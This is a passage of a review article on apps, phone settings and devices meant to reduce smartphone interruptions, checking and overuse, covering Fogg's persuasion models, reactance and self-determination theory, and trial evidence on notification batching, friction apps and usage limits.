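# Apps, robots and devices that steer phone habits, and the line between nudging and manipulation

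## What are these devices meant to change?

Digital self-control tools are apps, phone settings and objects that help people limit their own use of technology. The most familiar is a daily time limit on an app. Others put a short pause in front of Instagram or lock the phone for the evening, and some researchers have built robots and chatbots for the same purpose. Such tools have a very large number of potential users. Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, give a figure of 4.88 billion smartphone users worldwide in 2024, up from 2.27 billion in 2019.

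People who want to use their phones less may be trying to solve different problems. Some are bothered by notifications while they are trying to work. Others reach for the phone when nothing has arrived, or pick it up for a good reason and are still on it forty minutes later. These problems have different causes, so a tool that fixes one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### Interruptions, checking and overuse

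An interruption is a notification, a call or an urge to check that takes attention away from what a person was doing. Notifications and calls are technically the easiest to deal with, because the phone can hold them back. But notifications may prompt only a small share of phone use. For *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, Heitmayer had 37 people in their twenties, mostly in the London area, wear tiny cameras at eye level, and afterwards watched the recordings with them. The cameras caught 1,130 phone interactions, and in 89% of them the user picked up the phone without any notification.

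That number needs some care, because most of the participants kept their phones on silent or out of reach. Few alerts got through, and when one did, they nearly always dropped what they were doing. Notifications may well be the main problem for someone who has never muted them, but these people had muted theirs and were still on the phone for about one minute in every five. One participant, who had switched off alerts for many apps, said, "I find myself checking more regularly to see whether something's come up." *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (Zamani et al., 2026) cites earlier research that also found muting does not always reduce use and can increase checking, particularly among people who worry about missing something important.

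Habitual checking is therefore a separate target. Oulasvirta, Rattenbury and colleagues described it in *Habits make smartphone use more pervasive* (2012) as "brief, repetitive inspection of dynamic content quickly accessible on the device". In Heitmayer's recordings, about one interaction in six was a glance at the lock screen, lasting five seconds on average, and a notification prompted only 16% of those glances. Almost all the participants also "fidgeted", unlocking the phone, opening and closing an app or two, and putting it back. Whether people were at home or at work affected how long they stayed on the phone but had no clear effect on how often they reached for it. Many were surprised when they saw the footage, and some could not remember taking the phone out.

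Another target is overuse, which here means using a phone more than the person, on reflection, wants to, and is not a medical term. One of Heitmayer's participants spent an hour cooking, plated the food, and then used her phone for fifteen minutes while it went cold. Zheng and Choe tried to measure overuse directly. Up to 16 times a day for at least two weeks, they asked 37 Android users to rate on a ten-point scale whether they should stop or continue using their phones, and an app recorded how much longer each session lasted. In 28.3% of 5,772 answers, people leaned towards stopping, but in just over half of those cases they were still on the phone more than five minutes later.

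In the same data, session length was a poor sign of overuse. About half of the sessions (51.4%) lasted more than five minutes after the question, but in roughly seven out of ten of these the person had not leaned towards stopping. A tool that relied on duration alone would therefore mostly interrupt people who were not inclined to stop. Zheng and Choe admit that their cut-offs are arbitrary. They also recruited only people who wanted to cut down, and dropped five who almost always answered "continue", so overuse is probably rarer in the general population than in this sample. Some cases are hard to classify whatever the cut-off. One man with insomnia had tried leaving his phone on another floor, found that this mostly made him more anxious about sleep, and went back to using it in bed. He knew this was "not ideal" but had decided it was good enough for now.

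Total screen time may also miss what bothers people. *Stop Fiddling With Your Phone and Go Offline* (Lassila, Aledavood and colleagues, 2026) links a feeling of information overload to sparse online sessions, meaning many short visits to the phone. Aalto University's *Fragmented phone use not total screen time* calls fragmentation the "main driver" of overload, but usage records can't support that causal claim, because feeling overloaded might make people check their phones more. Still, someone with this complaint could halve their hours on the phone and feel no better if they cut only long evening sessions.

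### How a checking habit forms

Habits are usually described as a cue, a routine and a reward. *Habit Formation to Enhance Implementation of Evidence-based Practice*, a paper about changing what clinicians do, describes how they form. A person decides to do something, does it, and repeats it in the presence of the same cues until the cue can set off the action with little deliberation. With a phone, the cue might be a queue at a coffee shop, the routine unlocking the phone and opening a messaging app, and the reward a new message. Often there is no new message, but *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* notes that a routine can continue without the reward once it has become automatic. That would fit the fidgeting in Heitmayer's footage.

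Most of the cues for phone use have nothing to do with the phone itself. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling the Engagement-Disengagement Cycle of Compulsive Phone Use*, interviewed 39 people aged 14 to 64 and had them demonstrate their habits on their own phones. Four common triggers were empty moments, tedious tasks, social awkwardness, and the expectation of a message or some news. Participants mentioned waiting for frozen food to heat up and sitting through the long intro of a Netflix show. Silencing a phone removes none of these triggers and may strengthen the last one. The sample was mostly young and came from one American metropolitan area with a large tech industry, so the list may be incomplete. Heitmayer, in *It’s Like Being Gone For A Second*, sorted the circumstances before 221 lock-screen checks into eight categories.

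A habit can also start a session that then turns into overuse. Participants in the camera study described being "in a loop", opening the same apps in the same order after they had finished what they picked up the phone to do. Interactions that directly followed other phone use lasted 104 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds for those that followed another activity. Researchers have given less attention to how sessions end. In *Won’t Stop ’Til You Get Enough?*, Ernst and Schnauber-Stockmann (2025) collected reports on 1,893 TikTok and Instagram sessions from 118 people and distinguished five ways of stopping, depending on cues in the person, the surroundings and the app.

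### The dispute over "smartphone addiction"

Many people call all of this addiction, and a good deal of research does too. Psychologists have written questionnaires such as the Smartphone Addiction Scale. Tran and colleagues list studies that connect high scores on such questionnaires to family conflict, worse academic performance and poor sleep, and others in which people with weaker impulse control use their phones more. Their review also covers objections to the term. Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues argue that an absorbing, frequent activity is not an addiction unless it also brings distress and impairs the person's functioning. Billieux and colleagues found no evidence that problematic phone use rests on the same brain mechanisms as recognised addictions. Newer findings may weaken that second objection. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* cites findings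 of heightened reactions to platform cues and altered reward processing in problematic users, though it calls the evidence on short videos in particular "emerging".

*Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* points out that neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5-TR and the ICD-11, defines social media addiction as a disorder. Without an agreed diagnosis, the number of people counted as addicted depends heavily on the questionnaire and the cut-off. *Social media addiction* summarises a meta-analysis by Cheng and colleagues in which prevalence estimates ran from 0 to 82%, a range that seems too wide to guide parents or policymakers. The average was 5%, 13% or 25%, depending on how strict the classification was.

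People may also be too quick to call themselves addicted. Nautilus' *You may not need to slow your scroll* reports that two researchers at Caltech and UCLA, who first studied 380 American adults who used Instagram, concluded that the language of addiction is neither accurate nor helpful for most people. They then ran an experiment, which an expert describes for Science Media Centre Spain (2025). One group reflected on Instagram use as an addiction before answering questions about their own use, while a control group only answered the questions. The first group felt less in control and guiltier. If that result holds up, a tool that tells its users they are addicts could weaken the self-control it is supposed to support.

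*Beyond physical isolation* separates habitual checking, which can go on without major impairment, from problematic smartphone use, in which a smaller group of people lose control and fail to cut back, and their sleep, work or relationships suffer. Most self-control apps serve habitual checkers, and evidence from one group may not apply to the other. Zheng and Choe object that addiction scores are a poor fit for these tools, which need to classify moments of use rather than people, because someone with a high score still uses the phone to find the right bus.

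### Logged and self-reported use

People's estimates of their phone use often disagree with logs kept by the phone. In *Beyond Self-Report*, Andrews, Ellis and colleagues (2015) compared the two for 23 people over two weeks. Participants estimated their total time well enough for rough purposes, but their estimates of how many times a day they used their phones bore no relation to the logs. That makes sense if much of the checking is automatic and goes unnoticed. In a covert observation study by Abeele and colleagues, a quarter of the participants had trouble correctly recalling whether they had used their phone in the previous ten minutes.

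Self-reports of phone use are also inaccurate in larger comparisons. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports fell within 5% of the logged time. *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children* attributes the errors to poor recall, the wish to give a respectable answer, and the difficulty of adding up many short episodes. The errors run in both directions, so no simple correction will remove them. Some studies find that people underestimate their total use but overestimate their time on social media. The Singaporean students in *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* overestimated their total by about 25% (a difference that was not statistically significant), and young people in an earlier Hong Kong study overestimated theirs by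 65%.

Relying on self-reported phone use is a serious problem in trials of self-control tools. Participants know whether they have the app and what the researchers hope to see, so they may report less use out of politeness or optimism. Feedback apps make the problem worse by showing people their actual use, which may change their estimates even if their behavior stays the same. Self-reported counts are close to useless for testing whether a tool reduces phone checking. The choice of measure also affects the case for intervening at all, because links between screen time and poor well-being come mostly from self-reports, while studies that use logs typically find weak correlations or none.

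Logs have gaps too. Zheng and Choe had to discard 202 sessions in which a phone lay unlocked and unused. A log also can't record what the person was doing before they picked up the phone, or whether they were glad they did. In *Investigating Phubbing in Everyday Life*, Reiter, Sakel and colleagues (2024) studied "phubbing", or ignoring the people one is with in favour of the phone. For 320 people, they matched phone logs to the times of face-to-face conversations and compared the result with a standard questionnaire. No correlation between the two was higher than .24. The mismatch may come partly from the questionnaire, which also asks how people feel about their phones, and partly from the logs, which count looking up a restaurant together as phubbing. A trial of overuse needs both a log of what people did and their own account of whether they wanted to do it.

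### Kinds of tool, and who does the steering

Yap, Fokas and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions*, gathered 70 interventions for people aged 10 to 24 and grouped them by how they work. The table groups interventions slightly differently and gives one example of each kind. Two examples come from other sources. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) describes the feedback tool, and Reiter and colleagues mention the object on the table, which Choi and colleagues built.

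| Kind of tool | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Shows people their own use | A notification tied to a usage target that the user has set for an app |
| Friction | Adds a small effort or delay before an action | One Sec, an app that makes the user wait and confirm before a chosen app opens |
| Defaults | Changes what happens if the user does nothing | A phone that comes with every alert off except messages from people |
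| Limits and locks | Caps use or blocks it | A timer that closes a game after thirty minutes a day |
| Social cues | Makes phone use visible to others, or draws on the company present | An object on the table that moves and lights up when someone in the group uses a phone |
| Conversation | Discusses the behaviour with the user | A chatbot that asks why the user ended a phone-free session early |

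Many products combine several of these. Apple's Screen Time, for instance, both reports use and sets limits.

Different people and organizations can control the same tool. Often the user chooses it, as when someone installs One Sec because they have decided that they open Instagram too much. Parents set limits on a child's phone, schools ban phones from classrooms, and some employers restrict personal phones during working hours. The app maker decides how long the pause lasts and what message the user sees, and it may need people to keep the app to stay in business. TikTok has its own reminders to take a break, and Zheng and Choe cite research in which users felt that these threatened their freedom. But platforms also earn money from attention, and Tran and colleagues observe that this gives designers a reason to work against the limits users would set for themselves.

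What counts as success depends on who is doing the steering. Whether someone overuses their phone depends on what they want on reflection, but a school that bans phones wants pupils to pay attention, whether or not the pupils think they have a problem. Zheng and Choe ask, without answering, whether people who see nothing wrong with their own phone use need an intervention at all, and who could judge that.

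Any of these parties might use persuasion, a nudge or coercion to get someone to put the phone down. Persuasion changes what people think or do by offering reasons or appeals that they are free to reject, such as a message about the benefits of sleep. A nudge changes how choices are presented, in a way that predictably alters behaviour but leaves every option open and easy to choose. A phone that turns its screen grey at ten o'clock, with one tap to turn the colour back on, is a nudge. Coercion makes people comply through force or threats, or by taking the alternatives away. A lock that a parent puts on a teenager's phone against the teenager's will is coercion, however mild. If the teenager sets the same lock for herself, it is precommitment, because she is restricting her own later choices.

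## How is a device supposed to change a habit?

Much of the theory behind these tools comes from BJ Fogg, a behavioural scientist at Stanford University who began studying how computers can persuade people in the 1990s. In *Persuasive Computers* (1998), Fogg defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think. A later definition, quoted in *Do Persuasive Designs Make Smartphones More Addictive?* (2021), adds that the technology must work "without using coercion or deception".

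Persuasion in this sense requires intent. In Fogg's example, a rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas but doesn't persuade them. Machines have no intentions either, so Fogg traced a device's persuasive purpose to its designer, to someone who gives it to another person, or to a user who adopts it to change their own behaviour. A mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become more organised is trying to persuade him, whatever the manufacturer intended. Fogg advised researchers to concentrate on the designer's purposes, and *Behavior change beyond intervention* notes that they largely have. Someone who installs One Sec to break their own Instagram habit also fits Fogg's scheme, but researchers have given that case less attention.

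### Tool, medium and social actor

Fogg argued that a computer can persuade in three roles. As a tool, it makes an action easier or supplies information for a decision. His examples include a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a chosen range. As a medium, it gives people an experience, often of cause and effect. A computer at a San Francisco science museum showed visitors how the imaginary sexual choices they made would change their risk of contracting HIV. A computer becomes a social actor when it has a voice, a face or a role such as coach, because people then respond to it partly as they would to a person. A character on a children's CD-ROM praised users for eating vegetables. Researchers have since given physical robots the same role, as *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes.

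One object can play all three roles. Fogg imagined an office recycling bin that weighs the paper and works out how many trees it has saved (tool), shows a picture of a tree that grows as the bin fills (medium), and thanks people aloud (social actor). The phone app Forest uses almost the same picture: a virtual tree grows while the user stays off the phone and dies if they give in. In his 2003 book, *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg acknowledged that most products mix the roles. He had doubts about the social role, and told Affective Design in an interview that people would rather have tools, and that someone who stops for petrol does not want the pump to ask how they are.

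### Fogg's seven methods

The book also lists seven ways a computer can persuade as a tool. Fogg wrote it before most people had smartphones, so the examples in the table are newer than the methods.

| Method | How it works | What it could look like on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Makes the wanted action simpler | One button that silences everything for an hour |
| Tunnelling | Leads people through a fixed series of steps that they have agreed to follow | A set-up guide that asks for a goal, then a list of apps, then a bedtime |
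| Tailoring | Fits the information to the person | A report on the two apps the user opens most |
| Suggestion | Proposes an action at a good moment | A message at the user's usual bedtime |
| Self-monitoring | Shows people their own behaviour | A daily count of unlocks |
| Surveillance | Lets someone else see the behaviour | A weekly report to a friend |
| Conditioning | Rewards the wanted behaviour | A streak of days under the limit |

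These methods can backfire. Lockton (2009), in *Persuasive Lens*, warns that if reduction removes the steps at which people think, it can produce the mindless behaviour the designer wanted to prevent. Tunnelling can lead people somewhere they would not otherwise go. Lockton's example is a PDF reader installer that presented a change of search engine as a default step. Fogg insisted that surveillance must be overt and discussed people who comply in public without accepting the goal in private. For example, a teenager whose parents see a weekly report might leave her phone alone at dinner and make up for it on a friend's tablet. Fogg put surveillance and conditioning among the methods that "raise red flags" ethically, and Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) had already proposed design principles in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*.

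Most of Fogg's methods were meant to get people to do more of something, but people who overuse their phones want to do less. Friction reverses his method of reduction by making an unwanted action harder. Lockton describes an older example for smokers, the Nicostopper, which holds ten cigarettes and releases them only at set intervals. A timed lockbox for phones works in much the same way.

An Irish trial with 90 participants tested self-monitoring with a step counter. Everyone carried a phone that counted their steps, but after the first week only one group could see the count. Both groups received information about exercise and a target of roughly 10,000 steps a day. After eight weeks, the group that could see its steps had increased its daily count by 1,029 steps more than the other group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 214 to 1,843, so the effect could be quite small or fairly large.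 For *Patients’ experiences of using a smartphone application to increase physical activity* (2014), Casey, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 12 of the participants and recognised five of Fogg's methods in what they described. One person called the app a "little boss in my pocket" and was happy to keep it on. Others felt pressure, or frustration when they missed the target. The trial shows that seeing the count helped people walk more, but the interviews can't show how much each of the five methods contributed, or whether a counter would help people do less of something.

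### Motivation, ability and a prompt

Fogg later condensed his account of behaviour into a formula, B = MAP, which he calls universal on his website, *Fogg Behavior Model*. A behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt come together at the same moment. Kronhardt and Gerken (2026) summarise the three terms in *Systemic Digital Exploitation and Counteractive Persuasive Technologies*. Motivation comes from pleasure or pain, hope or fear, and acceptance or rejection by other people. Ability means how easy the action is for this person right now, which depends on whatever they have least of, such as time, money or mental energy. The prompt is the cue to act. If the person already has the motivation and ability, a plain signal is enough. Otherwise the prompt also has to raise the motivation or make the action easier.

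Fogg draws the model as a graph, with motivation on one axis, ability on the other and a curve between them. A prompt works if the person is above the curve, so strong motivation can make up for a difficult action, and an easy action needs very little motivation. Checking a phone is very easy, which may be why people do it when they are only faintly curious.

Suppose someone is writing a report when their phone buzzes with a message from a friend. The buzz is the prompt. They like the friend and wonder what the message is about, so they have some motivation. The phone is beside the keyboard and unlocks at a glance, so reading the message takes two seconds. All three elements are present, and the person opens the message. If the phone had been upstairs, they might have heard the buzz and stayed in their chair. If the buzz had announced a sale at a shoe shop, they might have ignored it.

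According to Fogg, taking away any one of the three elements stops the behaviour. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he removes prompts from his own phone by turning off "tons of notifications". The phone acts as a tool here, doing work that the user would otherwise have to do by willpower. But this removes only the prompts that the phone produces. Fogg points out that a prompt can also come from routine, as when walking through the kitchen leads someone to open the fridge, and in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023) he gave hunger as an example of an internal prompt. Phone settings can't remove prompts such as boredom or a queue at a coffee shop, and most of the interactions in Heitmayer's recordings began without a notification.

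Lowering a person's ability to check the phone works whatever the prompt was. The person can leave the phone in another room, or an app can insert a pause before Instagram opens. The pause is again a tool that channels behaviour, this time by adding a barrier. Under the model, a small barrier should stop weakly motivated checks but not strongly motivated ones. A ten-second wait might end a bored glance at Instagram, but it is unlikely to stop someone who expects news from a hospital. That could be an advantage, because the checks that get through are more likely to matter to the person. It is also a weakness, because someone who badly wants to keep scrolling at midnight will wait the ten seconds too.

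Motivation is harder to change. Michigan Public suggests making the phone less enticing by turning the screen black-and-white and replacing the home screen with a plain list of apps. These settings work as a medium because they change the experience of using the phone. Forest also changes that experience, by giving the user something to lose. A weekly report of hours spent is a tool that supplies information, while a chatbot that asks why someone ended a phone-free session early is a social actor, because it adds the wish for approval as a motive. A reminder to stop scrolling adds a new prompt for a different behaviour. If it arrives as a notification when the phone is lying untouched, it may start the session it was meant to prevent.

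### The same parts, used to lengthen use

Companies that want people to use their products more can use the same three elements. Nir Eyal's *Hooked*, a guide for product designers, describes a "Hook model" whose four stages are a trigger, an action, a variable reward and an investment. Eyal takes his account of the action directly from Fogg. He writes that "doing must be easier than thinking", and that the more effort an action takes, the less likely people are to do it.

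The other two stages turn a single action into a habit. A variable reward is one the user can't predict, such as a funny video that appears only some of the time. This is conditioning, and Lockton's example is the fruit machine, which keeps people playing by paying out at irregular intervals. The investment is something the user puts in, such as a photo, a comment or a new person to follow, and it sets up the next trigger. Someone who answers the friend's message will probably get a reply, and then the phone buzzes again.

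Almost every change that a self-control tool makes reverses one of these stages. Apps send notifications, and the tool holds them back. Infinite scroll and autoplay save users the effort of choosing what to see next, and the tool restores some of that effort. Fogg's website uses Facebook as a model of good prompting because Facebook sent him an automatic message to bring him back to an account he had neglected. *Changing users' security behaviour towards security questions* (2017) applies Fogg's methods to an educational game that would congratulate players for returning every day and express disappointment when they did not. Helpful and addictive products can therefore use the same methods. Eyal has written for both sides, following *Hooked* with *Indistractable*, a book about resisting distraction.

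### Why people push back

B = MAP models whether someone will act at a given moment. It largely leaves out how people feel about being steered, which two other theories suggest will decide whether they keep a tool. One is the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. When people believe they are free to do something and someone threatens that freedom, they are motivated to get it back. They may want the forbidden thing more, do it anyway, or turn against whoever imposed the rule. The reaction should be stronger when the freedom matters to them and the restriction is severe. A hard lock should therefore provoke more reactance than a short pause, and a parent's lock more than one people set for themselves. Even a lock that someone sets for themselves at lunchtime may feel like another person's rule at midnight.

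There is some evidence for this in a study of InteractOut, an app that makes tapping and swiping slightly more awkward. According to Michigan Engineering's *Managing screen time by making phones slightly more annoying to use* (2024), around 62% of participants kept its interventions on for the day, compared with 36% for a timed lockout. The figures fit reactance, but people also switch off a lockout because they need the app to answer somebody. Participants found InteractOut too intrusive in games that need precise movements, and it did less to limit video apps, where people hardly touch the screen.

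Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is about the kind of motivation people have as well as the amount. Kronhardt and Gerken describe the three needs it rests on: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). The theory also orders reasons for acting by how far a person has made them their own. Someone might stay off the phone at dinner because an app has locked it, because they would feel guilty about breaking a streak, because they value the conversation, or because being attentive to their family has become part of who they are. People with any of these reasons behave the same way while the app is running, but the theory predicts that those with the first two are more likely to go back to their old habits when it stops.

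Some researchers whom Kronhardt and Gerken cite object that the motivation from apps that rely on games and rewards collapses once the novelty fades or the tool is gone. Rewards can also replace the goal they were supposed to serve. Some people with fitness trackers walk in circles around the house to collect points, and a person with a phone-free streak could maintain it by scrolling on a laptop. Reactance theory predicts that people will resist a controlling tool while they have it. Under self-determination theory, a tool that nobody resents can still fail later. A trial that ended the day people removed the app would miss that failure.

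### Do the models predict anything?

The main complaint about Fogg's models is that they sort designs into types without predicting how well a design will work. A designer can't use B = MAP to work out whether a five-second pause will cut Instagram use by 2% or 40%, or whether it will do better than a grey screen. The model is also hard to prove wrong. According to Fogg's website, when a behaviour does not occur, at least one element is missing, so if a reminder fails, one can always conclude afterwards that the person's motivation was too low. To test the model, researchers would have to measure motivation and ability in advance and then predict who will respond.

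The categories are not very stable either. Fogg's 2009 "Behavior Grid" sorted behaviour changes into 35 types, by factors such as whether the behaviour is new and whether it should increase or stop. Stanford Behavior Design Lab's *The Fogg Behavior Grid* acknowledges that this version "had weaknesses" and recommends a newer one with 15 types. Atkinson's *Captology* (2006) recommended changes to the three roles. *Persuasive Apps for Sustainable Waste Management* mentions a more practical weakness, that designers could not turn the principles into software requirements. Harri Oinas-Kukkonen and Marja Harjumaa tried to fix that with a framework of 28 design principles, but Xu and colleagues note that critics find gaps and overlapping principles in it.

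Fogg replies that the models are for people who build things. In *My innovations in Behavior Design*, he calls his frameworks accurate as well as practical, and suggests that academics may find his work "too practical". He has also defended B = MAP as a way for a design team to reach a shared understanding of the problem. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a checklist, because a team that has asked where the prompt comes from is less likely to build a notification blocker for people who check their phones out of boredom. His website also says that more than 1,900 academic publications refer to the model, but citations are evidence that researchers find it useful rather than that it is accurate.

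Predicting the size of an effect takes a different kind of model from Fogg's formula. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song built an economic model of digital addiction and estimated it from a randomised experiment. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media are habit-forming. When people could limit their own future screen time, they used their phones substantially less, which suggests that they had trouble with self-control. The economists estimate from the model that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it doesn't help a designer choose between a pause, a lock and a robot.

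## Do apps and phone settings reduce interruptions and time on the phone?

In trials, apps and phone settings usually reduce time on the phone, by roughly 20 to 50 minutes a day while people keep using them. But most of these trials were short and small, and several lost a large share of their participants. In the few where researchers kept logging phone use after removing the tool, use tended to climb back. There is less evidence on interruptions and on how often people check their phones than on total time, and it looks better for interruptions than for checking.

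### Silencing and batching notifications

A notification can distract people even if they don't pick up the phone. In a 2015 experiment, Stothart and colleagues found that receiving one could hurt performance on a task as much as texting or talking on the phone. Holding notifications back should therefore help people concentrate, and there is some evidence that it does.

In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2017), Pielot and Rello had 30 volunteers switch off alerts on all their devices for 24 hours and compared that day with an ordinary one. Without alerts, the volunteers felt less distracted and more productive. They also felt less connected to the people around them and unable to respond as quickly as others expected, which made some of them anxious. About two thirds said they meant to change how they handled notifications, and two years later half of the participants were still doing so.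 That is good persistence for this field, but people who volunteer for a day without alerts are probably keener on the idea than most.

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test with 237 people over two weeks. They randomly assigned participants to get their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. People who got three batches a day reported being more attentive, more productive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people with normal notifications. People who got none had few of these benefits and were more anxious and more afraid of missing out, perhaps because, unlike people who got batches, they had to check their phones to find out whether anyone had written. Batching did very little to reduce problematic phone use, and the groups' scores on a questionnaire about it differed by less than one point.

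Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues had people disable their notifications for a week and found no reduction in screen time or in how often they checked their phones. This fits Heitmayer's recordings, in which people began most interactions without a notification. Receiving notifications in batches a few times a day therefore looks worth trying for someone whose notifications keep interrupting their work, but it probably won't help someone who reaches for the phone unprompted.

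### Showing people their own use

Many self-control tools rest on the idea that people don't know how much they use their phones and would cut down if they did. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* tested this with undergraduates in Bangladesh. After a baseline week, the researchers' app set each student a daily target for every app and sent notifications once the student had used up half of it. Each target equaled the student's average use, with a minimum of one hour and a maximum of four, so students could meet most targets without changing anything. Average phone use fell from 41.4 hours a week to 39.0, or about 21 minutes a day. In the third week the notifications stopped, and use rose to 42.4 hours.

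The rebound is mild evidence that the notifications had an effect. But the experiment had no control group, and with 16 students and a change of 6%, ordinary week-to-week variation could produce the same pattern. The experiment began with 33 students. Some of the other 17 removed the app or withdrew its permissions because they worried about privacy, and on some phones the battery-saving feature kept shutting the app down.

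Vu and Tagliabue (2025), in *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, randomly assigned 22 iPhone users aged 19 to 30 to one of two groups for seven days. People in one group checked their total in Apple's Screen Time every night. People in the other also set App Limits, which cap the daily time on chosen apps, and Downtime, which blocks most of the phone during chosen hours. Users can dismiss both with a tap, so they count as nudges. Seventeen people finished, eight in one group and nine in the other. The group with limits averaged 328 minutes a day on their phones and the tracking group 299, a difference that was far from statistically significant. The study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

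The daily figures are a little more informative than the averages. The group with limits started at around 450 minutes, dropped steeply by the third day and ended close to the tracking group. According to *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, the old pattern began to return after a few days. Participants said they had broken their own limits about half the time, yet they rated the feature 9 out of 10 for reducing phone use before bed, while the tracking group gave it 5. The researchers did not log bedtime use separately, so the participants might be right, but this is also the kind of answer people give about a tool they have made an effort to set up.

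This was a smaller version of an experiment by Zimmermann and Sobolev, which Vu and Tagliabue describe. In the original, people who only tracked their use did not reduce it. Those who set limits cut down gradually and slightly, while those who turned their screens grey cut down immediately and by more. Participants had expected conscious self-regulation to work best.

So feedback on its own looks weak, even though people in the Irish step-counter trial who could see their steps walked more. The difference may be that people can raise a low step count by going for a walk, but they can't undo hours already spent on their phones.

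### A pause before or during use

Adding friction has worked better. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, studied 280 people for six weeks. One Sec adds a short wait before an app opens, then lets users choose not to open it. On average, people backed out of 36% of their attempts. By the end, they were also attempting to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. Counting both changes, the researchers estimated that openings fell by 57%.

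The 57% drop in openings is large, but everyone in the field study had the app, so there is no way of knowing how much openings would have fallen without it. People tend to install such an app when they feel their phone use is out of hand, and some of them would have cut down anyway. The figure also counts openings rather than minutes, and a person who opens Instagram half as often but stays twice as long each time spends just as much time on it. Participants did report spending less time in the apps, but self-reported time is a poor measure.

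There is also a conflict of interest. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation that covers the study, reports that a commercial partner helped develop the app, and the company's site, one sec, describes Grüning as part of its team. This doesn't make the data wrong, but a replication by people with no stake in the product would be useful.

The researchers also ran an online experiment with 500 people that separately tested the wait, the message asking people to reflect, and the button for backing out. They measured how many social media clips people chose to watch. The button had the strongest effect, the wait had some, and the message had none. This suggests designers would do better to give people an easy way to back out than to put so much thought into the wording of such messages.

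*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) covered a longer period, using data from 1,039 One Sec users over an average of 13.4 weeks and a survey of 249 of them. Nearly everyone used One Sec to limit social media, and attempts to open the chosen apps fell. When users took breaks from One Sec, they slipped back, but they quickly recovered when they switched it on again. One Sec therefore seems to hold the habit back while it is running rather than remove it. The study again had no comparison group, and people who keep an app for three months are a select group.

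*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports a better-controlled trial of Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen reminder when a session runs past a limit the user has set. The user can then quit or carry on. The researchers randomly assigned 70 iPhone users, with an average age of 26, to the app or a control group for three weeks. By the third week, people with the app were spending about 29 minutes a day less on social media than the control group's change would predict (95% confidence interval 16 to 43 minutes).

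Scores for problematic smartphone use improved too. Participants' confidence that they could regulate their social media use rose by about the same amount in both groups, which suggests that the reminders themselves limited use. If so, the benefit would probably shrink once people delete the app.

### Vibrations and time limits

In *Good Vibrations* (2018), Okeke and colleagues tested whether an irritating vibration could reduce Facebook use. They recruited 50 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Once a participant had used up a daily allowance of Facebook, the phone vibrated every few seconds until they left the app. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because the wanted behaviour is rewarded by stopping something unpleasant. The trial had a control group and consisted of a week of normal use, a week of vibrations and a week without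 them. Facebook use fell by more than 20% during the week of vibrations and returned to normal afterwards.

*A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* reports that 26 of the 31 participants who gave an opinion found the vibrations irritating, and Vu and Tagliabue describe many as frustrated and dissatisfied. The irritation may be why the vibrations worked, but few people seem likely to keep them on voluntarily, and the one-week test can't show whether they would.

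The best evidence on limits comes from an experiment with around 2,000 American Android users by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, the economists who estimated how much social media use comes from self-control problems. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits on individual apps for the days ahead, which is a form of precommitment. Over 12 weeks, this group spent about 22 minutes (16%) less per day on social media, web browsers and YouTube than people who could not set limits. This average includes people who had the option but never used it, so it is lower than the effect on those who did. It is also more useful for predicting what would happen if the option were widely available.

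The economists also paid some participants to cut down for three weeks. The payments had a much bigger effect, cutting use by around 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after they ended people still used these apps about 19 minutes a day less. By contrast, Okeke's participants returned to their usual use after one week of vibrations, as did the Bangladeshi students after one week of notifications. Perhaps a week is too short to weaken a habit, or perhaps people who choose how to cut down learn something that people avoiding a vibration do not. The trials differ in too many ways to tell.

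Stricter tools seem to work better. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites earlier studies in which tools cut screen time more when they added more friction or enforced limits more severely, and adds that users expect this. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review in which strong lockouts outperformed notifications, but users often complained about rigid restrictions. Reactance theory would predict both findings. Designers face a trade-off, because the tools with the largest effect in a three-week study may also be the ones people are most likely to delete the week after it ends.

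### Ten settings at once, or no mobile internet

Researchers at McGill University tested a set of ten small nudges, such as reducing notifications, keeping the phone out of reach at night and switching the display to grey. Participants chose which to follow and how strictly. In a first study of 51 people, most of them students, average screen time fell by 76 minutes a day in two weeks, from 4.67 to 3.40 hours. That study had no control group.

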